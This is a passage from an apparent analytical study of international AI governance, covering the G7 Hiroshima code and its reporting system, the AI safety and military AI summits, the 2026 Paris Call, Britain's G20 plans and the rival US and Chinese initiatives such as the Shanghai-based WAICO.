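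Japanese accounts do not identify who led the drafting, but the Government of Japan's account supports the same conclusion. The government explains that the negotiators kept much of the wording abstract so that people with different views could agree to it. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" to have included some specific provisions as well. The government's two examples are the list of risks and the labelling of AI-generated content, both of which come largely from the American text.

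### European and Japanese traces

The OECD's AI Principles are an acknowledged source for the code, which repeats some of their wording. Under the principles, developers should ensure that others can trace how they built a system, "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during" its lifecycle. The same phrase appears in the code's first action. Japan had helped start the OECD's work, but the phrase has no counterpart in the Takamatsu handout.

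European influence shows mostly in the code's vocabulary. The code uses "placement on the market", a term from EU product law. At the time, the EU was also negotiating its AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and bans some uses. The code has a similar provision against developing systems in ways that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights, and it calls such uses "not acceptable". Its references to "systemic risks" and instructions for use also resemble the AI Act. Some of these phrases may have come from elsewhere, since American and OECD documents also recommend managing risk.

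The EU didn't get binding rules from the G7, but it had little need for them because the AI Act would bind any company selling in Europe. It did need the code not to obstruct the Act. A sentence allowing each jurisdiction to take its "own unique approaches" protected both the Act and the looser American and Japanese rules.

The clauses that seem to come from Japan are the hardest to find. Japan wanted national rules to be interoperable, and the code's action on technical standards uses that word. The list the leaders drew up in Hiroshima included the protection of intellectual property, but all the members had approved that list, not only Japan. In the code, this item became encouragement to adopt "appropriate safeguards".

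The voluntary form suited Japan too. According to Ichikawa, the government committed to nonbinding guidelines for business in 2022, and The Japan Times (2023) quoted an unnamed official who expected Japan's rules to be closer to the American approach than to the European one. But the American commitments were also voluntary, and the G7 has no power to regulate companies, so a code from any other G7 chair would almost certainly have been voluntary.

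Without Japan's initiative, a text based on the same American commitments would probably have emerged in another forum. The White House had already announced that it wanted an international code, and Britain's AI safety summit opened two days after the G7 published its own. Japan's influence on the content was therefore small, but it provided a deadline and a setting in which the EU and the United States accepted the same text. Neither could have arranged that as easily while they disagreed about regulation. As in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, others had started the process, but the United States had a text ready and supplied most of the recognisable wording.

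### How much the fit with national rules proves

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the code with the main AI laws and guidelines of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found substantial overlap with all of them. They argue that the code could therefore serve as a common reference point. A company that followed it would already have done part of the work that each government expects, and would avoid some duplicate compliance work.

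This is good evidence of compatibility but poor evidence of influence, because most of the documents came first:

- The US standards agency NIST published its risk framework in January 2023.
- The American companies made their commitments in July.
- Canada issued its own voluntary code in September.
- Britain published its guide to safety practices in October, ahead of its summit.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the code as building on the members' existing policies, so the fit between the code and those policies mainly reflects the positions the negotiators started with.

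The example in the other direction comes from Japan, whose ministries published *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024. The guidelines directly include the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa link this to Japan's presidency of the G7 while the framework was being drafted. Stronger evidence of influence would be a foreign rule that changed after October 2023 to include something found in the code but in none of the earlier texts.

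The code's vagueness also makes it easier to fit with national rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this vagueness limits the code's practical use. It has no precise test for which systems count as advanced, no method for sorting them by risk and no standard form for reporting incidents. They recommend adding all three, along with audits and a way for injured people to obtain compensation. A more specific code would be more useful to companies, but it would conflict with national rules more often and be harder for members to agree on.

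### What Italy, Canada and France did with it

In Tallberg's theory, a chair gets some tolerance because the position rotates. Rotation also lets each new chair decide how much attention to give the previous chair's project.

Italy, the next chair, gave the process its main working part, a reporting system. The 2023 code already included a promise to develop monitoring tools. At Trento in March 2024, the ministers agreed in the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)* to introduce such tools for organisations that chose to apply the code. They turned to the OECD, which tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP. The G7 approved the final version in December, and the reporting system opened on 7 February 2025.

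Canada's presidency moved the emphasis to economic growth. In June 2025 the leaders launched a plan to help businesses adopt AI, and the plan's section on trust drew on the Hiroshima Process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) reported that Japan's vice-minister still stressed the importance of promoting the process at the ministers' meeting in Montréal that December. The ministers credited Italy with developing the reporting system and noted "the interest in its continued uptake".

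France devoted part of its 2026 presidency to AI security. In Paris on 29 May, the G7 ministers commended a revised reporting system and called it a key platform for making risk assessment methods more consistent. They replaced the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which the G7 had promoted in 2023 and 2024, with "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI, and used "safer" only about children online. They gave no reason, but the change probably suited the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025.

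Shortly before the leaders' June summit in Evian, a more urgent problem also arose when President Trump told the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that this prompted the G7 to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the models. The code did not help the other members, because it covers how companies develop AI and leaves governments free to decide who may use it.

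### What the companies report

The questionnaire follows the code's actions under seven headings, from identifying risks to labelling content, and mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, where companies that respond can also display the system's logo.

Organisations report on their own practices voluntarily, and the system includes no outside check on their answers. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, companies can for the first time offer comparable information about how they manage risk. In December 2025 the ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, so readers evidently had trouble using them.

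Participation has grown slowly, and the membership lists of two supporting groups have grown faster:

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that reported | 20 | 25 | 31 (revised questionnaire) |
| Members of the Friends Group | 56 | 66 | 70 |
| Members of the Partners' Community | 23 | 38 | 52 |

In July 2025 seven of the 20 reporting organisations were Japanese and six were American. None was British, French or Italian, although all three countries had endorsed the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all reported, which matters more than the total because the code is meant for developers of the most advanced systems. The total also included a South Korean preparatory school, so it is a poor measure of how much advanced AI the system covers. Amazon Web Services, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI had helped to design the questionnaire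 but were not among the 20.

By October 2026 the number of Japanese organisations was still seven, so all the growth since the first round had come from other countries, as 春夏冬 (2026) points out in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. This is a better sign for Japan's claim to influence than a rise at home would have been.

### Seventy friends

The Friends Group is the Japanese government's own addition to the process. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched it in May 2024, when Japan was chairing the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. It grew from 49 countries and regions to 66 by March 2026. The Partners' Community, which Japan had added a year earlier, then had 38 companies and other bodies. At a meeting in Tokyo that month, the members agreed on an action plan. Terakawa (2026), in *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, sees the plan as a shift from writing principles to applying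 them.

In 2026 the Friends Group passed the one-third threshold that Stimmer cites. But that threshold applies to states that have adopted a norm, and members of the group only have to support the "spirit" of the principles and the code. They take part in meetings and receive information, which makes membership attractive when so little is required. Of the 53 members in June 2024, 32 belonged to the G7 or the EU and so had already endorsed the texts, directly or through the EU.

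Some of the growth since then has come from governments that did not help draft the code, beginning with Cambodia, Malaysia and Vietnam. India, Kenya and Nigeria were early members. China, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were not on the May 2025 list. If the critical states for this norm are those whose companies build the most advanced systems, the United States is in the group and China, where several leading AI developers are based, is the main absentee.

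### The statement of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the French presidency held an online meeting of G7 ministers on the security of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. According to 春夏冬's summary of the chair's statement, based on the Japanese government's translation, the ministers discussed risks from cyberattacks, from models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of human control, and from criminals or terrorists seeking chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

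The ministers then considered what developers could do to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle, including before and during deployment and placement on the market. That sequence closely follows the code's first action. The main difference is that the 2023 text directs organisations to "take appropriate measures", whereas in 2026 the ministers discussed measures that developers could take. The code's wording was still in use three years later, after three other presidencies and a change of government in Washington, but only as a subject for discussion.

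The statement also lists existing work that the G7 should draw on, including the Hiroshima reporting system and the work of an international network of AI testing bodies, the main standards organisations and the OECD's working party on AI. It refers to the Hiroshima Process and the May declaration as the basis for closer cooperation. As a chair's statement, it carries less weight than the May declaration, which all the ministers issued.

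春夏冬 argues that this is a good outcome for Japan. If the G7 had created a new organisation, its members would have had to compete over its design and leadership from the start. Because the G7 is relying on existing work instead, Japan can bring in a framework it already helps to run. That outcome is not secure, though. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The October statement mentions only the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate tracks on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

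### What depends on the code

A company that ignores the code seems to face few legal consequences. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe how a text like this could gain legal effect if companies referred to it in contracts, courts considered it when deciding liability, or the EU drew on it in the codes of practice under the AI Act. The one actual adoption they cite, in Japan's business guidelines, is voluntary. The policy group CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners' Community, praised the process in 2025 but urged the G7 to turn its principles into enforceable law.

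The reporting system would probably continue for a while without Japanese support. The OECD hosts it, Italy and Canada have endorsed it, and large American companies have already answered its questions. It could still decline if those companies stopped updating their answers, since they have no obligation to continue.

The Friends Group depends much more on Japan. Japan launched it, hosted both of its in-person meetings in Tokyo and keeps the membership lists, and Iida has chaired it. When ministers met in Paris in May 2026, a Japanese minister called for more members and more reports, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Without that effort the group would probably stop meeting, although no government would have reason to leave.

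The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. As chair of the G20 in 2026, it reduced the OECD-based principles to a mention of past work, and it could treat the Hiroshima Process the same way. It could also easily keep the code of conduct, since most of it came from American companies' commitments. Either way, Japan will be just one of the members, and its next presidency is not due until 2030.

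## Hosting without dominance: AI safety summits, military AI summits and the Paris Call

Japan could take its code to the G7 because the group already existed and its members took turns chairing it. A government that calls a summit of its own has to persuade others to attend and then to sign, and has no claim on the next meeting. Since 2023 Britain, France, India, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits on AI. None of them is home to most of the leading AI companies, and none could impose a text on the United States or China. But they could choose the subject, send the invitations and pay for any follow-up work.

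### Four hosts and four subjects

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the most capable models and how they might go badly wrong. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that such models could do serious and even catastrophic harm.

*Economic Diplomacy*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists meeting titles that show later hosts kept the format but changed the subject. They dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first meeting.

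| Summit | Hosts | Who signed the main text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 61 countries | No | Yes | No |
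| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Seoul, leaders made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety. France wanted a text about access to AI, jobs and the environment. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) lists the digital divide and market monopolies among the declaration's priorities. Reuters quoted its description of what AI should be, in which "safe" was the fifth of seven adjectives. India moved the subject to economic development. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, Takaichi (2026) described the summit's goal as using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet. She also used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which Japan had promoted since the Hiroshima Process.

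Each host therefore strongly influenced the subject, but only for one round. Germany's power to delay the car-recycling directive also ended with its turn in the chair. The number of signatories rose as the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, as one would expect if governments sign more readily when a text asks less of them. But the comparison is imperfect because Britain invited far fewer governments than France or India did.

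Britain, which had started the series, conspicuously refused to sign the declaration in Paris, as did the United States. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported. Reuters reported another comment, that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

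That complaint was partly about a limit Britain had helped to set. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". National security is wider than military use, so Britain could still reasonably have wanted more on cyberattacks or terrorism. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new Trump administration. Australia, by contrast, signed the statement, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the text as continuing the earlier work (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*).

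### What Britain set up beside its declaration

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Britain pays for the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the review. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, followed by the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

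The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies, so a government can support it without promising anything, just as governments could use the Tallinn Manual without accepting its rules. The United States declined to back the report's second edition but could not stop its publication, because the experts control the text. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel, which may in time compete with the report for governments' attention.

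Britain also created an AI Safety Institute in 2023, staffed by technical experts who test advanced models. The United States announced one in the same week. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed an international network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco and has run joint tests of models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Americans dropped "safety" from theirs a few months later. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's term "safety" is gone from all three names, but the testing has continued.

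The third product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul by 16 developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework setting its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Britain's influence on these outcomes varied. Anthropic had published a safety framework before Bletchley, and OpenAI was working on one, so the idea wasn't British. But Britain had asked companies for their safety policies before the 2023 summit, and co-hosting in Seoul gave it a chance to turn the practice of a few companies into a common promise. The American institute probably would have existed anyway, since President Biden had just ordered a government programme of AI testing. Britain's strongest claim is to the International AI Safety Report. No other government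 had offered to pay for one, and without a summit there would have been no obvious moment for 30 governments to nominate experts to it.

### Military AI: a Dutch and Korean summit, and an American text

The civil summits left out military AI, but the Netherlands had already created a separate forum for it. In February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, it held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. They agreed that armed forces should use AI in accordance with international law and that humans should remain responsible, and they encouraged one another to write national strategies. Almost nothing in the text required governments to change what they were doing.

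The United States used the same occasion to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published the final version that November, and Vice-President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, announced the first group of supporters. Washington thus promoted its own document twice in one year while a smaller country was hosting a summit.

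The American declaration was not binding either, but it was more specific than the Dutch and Korean one. Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to:

- carry out legal reviews of military AI
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- test systems throughout their life and train the people who operate them
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

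| Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| American Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 of more than 90 attending | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

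The second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produced a longer text with more to object to. Under one sentence, humans should keep control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. A nearly identical sentence appeared in the first American draft of February 2023, but the Americans dropped it from their final version. South Korea hosted the summit and the Netherlands co-organised it, but the recognisable wording here was American, as it was in the Hiroshima code.

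China took part in the Seoul summit but didn't endorse the Blueprint. Its sentence on nuclear weapons may be one reason, but probably not a sufficient one, because two months later President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have been more willing to agree to this directly with Washington than to sign a document that American allies had prepared.

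At the third summit, hosted by Spain, 35 governments signed, or 41% of those present, compared with about two thirds in Seoul. They included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The text set out 20 principles on matters such as clear chains of command, risk assessment and sharing information about national oversight. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign anything, so the decline can't be put down to the text alone. But it does show how little the earlier endorsements had committed anyone. The United States had signed in The Hague and in Seoul, and a change of president was enough to end its support.

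### From the summits to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea had by then taken the subject to the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 states abstaining. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked governments for their views, which the Secretary-General collected in a report. A second resolution a year later called for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

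The resolution won the votes of 159 governments, whereas 61 had endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul three months earlier. Most of that difference comes from the content of the two texts. Voting for the resolution only meant agreeing that the subject deserved discussion, because the resolution left out the Blueprint's detailed undertakings.

The two hosts still influenced what the UN discusses. Its existing talks, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, dealt with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Dutch and Korean resolution also covers uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, which may affect who is killed even when no weapon is autonomous. Another government might eventually have proposed this, but the hosts had already held two summits and had a phrase, "AI in the military domain", that many delegations knew.

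At the first summit, the Netherlands also set up a Global Commission of experts, which published its recommendations in September 2025. Five months later, fewer governments signed than ever before, so an expert body does not guarantee political support.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to AI safety in 2026. On 21 September leaders from more than 20 countries published a call for stronger human control of the most advanced models, and France was not among the signatories that day, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November President Macron convened a meeting of his own at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. (It is unrelated to Macron's 2018 Paris Call, which concerned cyberspace.)

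The signatories made three broad commitments. They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about serious incidents. The full text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also has more particular promises:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
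- Developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Evaluators will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and the signatories will create a public repository for them.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model whose weights are public so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

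The promise on shutdown is the most concrete. The OECD's principles had called since 2024 for ways to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and the Call extends this to unreleased models. Other promises are weaker. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires nothing in a country whose authorities have set no standards. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Call sets no deadlines and puts nobody in charge of the repository.

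In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The objection is strong, because the Call is weaker on limits than the Seoul commitments it cites, in which companies at least promised to name a level of risk at which they would stop. A defender could answer that each company chose its own level in Seoul, and that comparable public test results might restrain companies more than thresholds nobody else can check, provided somebody builds the repository.

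### Who signed, and did Japan?

The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) differs from the one the Dutch ministry published a day later.

| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, and Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
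| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The list probably grew from six governments to nine. According to the Canadian page, the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". The Dutch text also matches the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not. But the Dutch page dates all nine signatures 9 November and omits a company that the Canadians included, so it isn't simply a later edition of the same list.

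Japan's position is the most puzzling. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed. As communications minister in 2016, she had handed out Japan's first AI principles at Takamatsu. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she warned of cyberattacks and loss of control in her speech and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, but it doesn't mention a refusal to sign or a reason for one.

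Japan is more likely to have signed after the first list of signatories appeared than to have refused, and the report of a refusal probably relied on that list. A refusal would have been odd, since the Call lists the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts it builds on. If it did refuse, Japan might have wanted to save its support for its own summit, or found "strict compliance" too firm for a government that prefers voluntary guidelines, but these are guesses.

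Britain's signature is also uncertain. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but does not mention signing. It came out before the French published the Call, so the omission is only weak evidence that Britain did not sign. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) describes what seems to be a separate French text, and doesn't show that the Call gained another signatory.

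Even on the longer list, at most four of the seven G7 members signed the Call, including France, which held the G7 presidency. The United States, Germany and Italy did not, but the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn did. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc, although Google and Meta had signed in Seoul. So of the three companies with the strongest public models, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Call.

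### Britain takes the subject to the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

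On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Each has a counterpart in the Paris Call of three weeks earlier. Both governments probably drew on ideas that had been common since the Bletchley and Seoul summits, in which case neither can claim much influence over the content. A less likely explanation is that Britain is carrying the French text to a larger group.

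Britain is better placed than most hosts in one respect, because it will both chair the talks and supply the first text. Its AI Security Institute is to set out standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and few other governments have an institute that could write them. In the trade talks, a ready text helped most with technical wording, and standards for testing models are technical.

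The guardrails are harder to get adopted, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States and China can each block them. The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026), and in September the G20's innovation ministers adopted principles that favour existing rules. China has its own plans, including a new international AI organisation. In the terms of the setter model, both countries can accept having no compact, and each may also insist on amendments. Britain will probably have to choose between a text that both accept and a more demanding one that a smaller group accepts. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico article in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), calls the second option a "coalition of the willing" and reports disagreements inside the British government.

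Britain has no AI law to offer as a model. It intends to seek international agreement before legislating, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, it will have neither an agreement nor a law. The EU did the reverse, passing its AI Act before seeking international agreement.

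British policy on AI has also been less steady than the country's continued interest in the subject suggests. Rishi Sunak called the first summit, Keir Starmer's government refused to sign the third one's statement, and Burnham now wants a global agreement. Enikos reports that Burnham at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. A state can lose interest in a process it started, so it helps to have set up something that keeps working without a prime minister's attention.

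### Statements and institutions

The Paris Call names the earlier work it builds on, so it offers a small test of what had lasted by November 2026. It cites two products of the AI summits, the companies' Seoul commitments and the network of testing institutes. It does not mention the leaders' declarations from Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi, or the 2025 Paris statement, although France hosted that summit. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, even though LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, supported the Call. One text is weak evidence, since diplomats cite whatever suits their current purpose. Still, later drafters can use a network that tests models, or a company's promise that can be compared with what the company did, but a declaration that AI should be safe and inclusive gives them nothing to use.

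Gordon Brown's G20 presidency, which Politico offers as Burnham's model, supports the same conclusion. Few people outside financial regulation could name the pledges in the 2009 London summit's communiqué, but the summit also turned an informal forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates their work.

Institutions last only while somebody pays for them and finds them useful. Britain's latest budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to EconoTimes, so its institute is safe for now. The network kept its members partly by dropping the word "safety". Britain had wanted governments to treat advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, but what it has kept is a group of specialists who know how to measure that risk.

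## The United States and China as competing authors of AI rules

Britain's plan for the G20 needs the consent of the United States and China, and both have been starting their own efforts to write AI rules since 2023. They began in the UN General Assembly, where each supported the other's text. By the autumn of 2026 China had founded an international organisation in Shanghai, while the United States preferred smaller groups of friendly governments and opposed much of the UN's work on AI.

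### Two resolutions in four months

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting about China's infrastructure lending. In the text, which the government reprinted in *Contribution by China* (2025), China asks states to give development and security equal weight. It also objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it mainly means American limits on exports of advanced chips, and supports talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI.

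The United States got a resolution through the General Assembly first, on 21 March 2024. The resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, passed without a vote, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. China's resolution, on capacity-building (helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they need to use AI), followed on 1 July. It also passed without a vote, with American support.

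Sponsors usually submit a General Assembly resolution only after bargaining over it in private, so the official drafts of the American and Chinese resolutions are poor evidence of what either government first wanted. Each government's earlier publications are a better baseline. The American resolution took the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 but left out the order's most demanding part, which made companies report their safety tests to the government. It also dealt at length with the gap between rich and poor countries, which mattered more to most of the Assembly.

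China gave up parts of its opening position too. Its complaint about coercive measures became a general call for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, and the idea of a UN institution disappeared. The Chinese resolution also uses the American phrase. Because any delegation could object to a line, each sponsor kept its subject and preferred adjectives but dropped whatever the other side would have refused.

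The non-discrimination clause still shows what China cared about. Biden's officials had prepared to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models at the two governments' May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva. The Chinese delegation steered the meeting to export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

### Washington turns to smaller groups

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In its AI plan that July, his administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international organisations to assert central control over AI. Kratsios had praised American diplomats in 2019 for helping to draft the OECD's AI principles.

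The administration still writes international texts. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply of chips and other materials for AI, with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026. Another 35 countries signed the American AI Opportunity Statement in June, and the G20's innovation ministers adopted the Carolina Principles in September. In each case Washington chose the subject and, except in the G20, which countries to invite.

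The State Department then drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, warning them against "duplicative initiatives". One line read "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) notes that the draft was undated, was still unsent in mid-August, and named neither China nor its new organisation. The draft is therefore good evidence that some American officials worried about governments joining both camps, but not that Washington had made any government choose between them.

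### Shanghai, from proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), for almost a year no other government announced that it would join.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement founding a global AI cooperation body. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the body a "natural development"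 of the 2023 initiative. That description overstates the continuity, since the initiative had called for an institution negotiated inside the UN and the new body is independent of the UN.

The conference that opened the next day drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026)), so most of the governments that came to Shanghai had not signed. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, China's state broadcaster reported. The total had reached 38 by mid-August.

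The count was still 38 on 9 November, according to China's foreign ministry, as reported by Xinhua. On 6 November China's legislature had approved ratification, making China the first country to ratify. The early rush therefore ended within about a month, although some governments may be waiting to see the organisation working.

No Western or strongly Western-aligned country signed in July, according to the foreign-policy magazine India's World. India's absence is more notable. The Hungarian journal Ludovika says China wanted the large emerging economies of the BRICS group to join, and Brazil, Russia and South Africa did. It gives Pakistan's membership as one reason India stayed away. India also had less need of another country's forum because it had hosted its own AI summit five months earlier.

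### What the founding agreement gives China

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. Most of its provisions would look ordinary in any international organisation.

| Feature | What the agreement provides | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Shanghai | China |
| Membership | Open to all states, if the Council approves | Existing members |
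| Decisions | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of members present and voting | Any large group of members |
| Chairperson | Elected by the Council, with regard to geographical balance | Probably several regions in turn |
| Money | Members' contributions, donations and income from projects | Rich donors |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | Whoever ratifies early |
| Withdrawal | At least a year's notice | Members with doubts |

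China has no veto under these voting rules. A valid meeting needs two thirds of the members, or 26 if all 38 signatories ratify. If 26 attend and all vote, 18 votes can pass a decision, or 47% of the membership. China could lose such a vote, but only if at least 18 other signatories voted against it.

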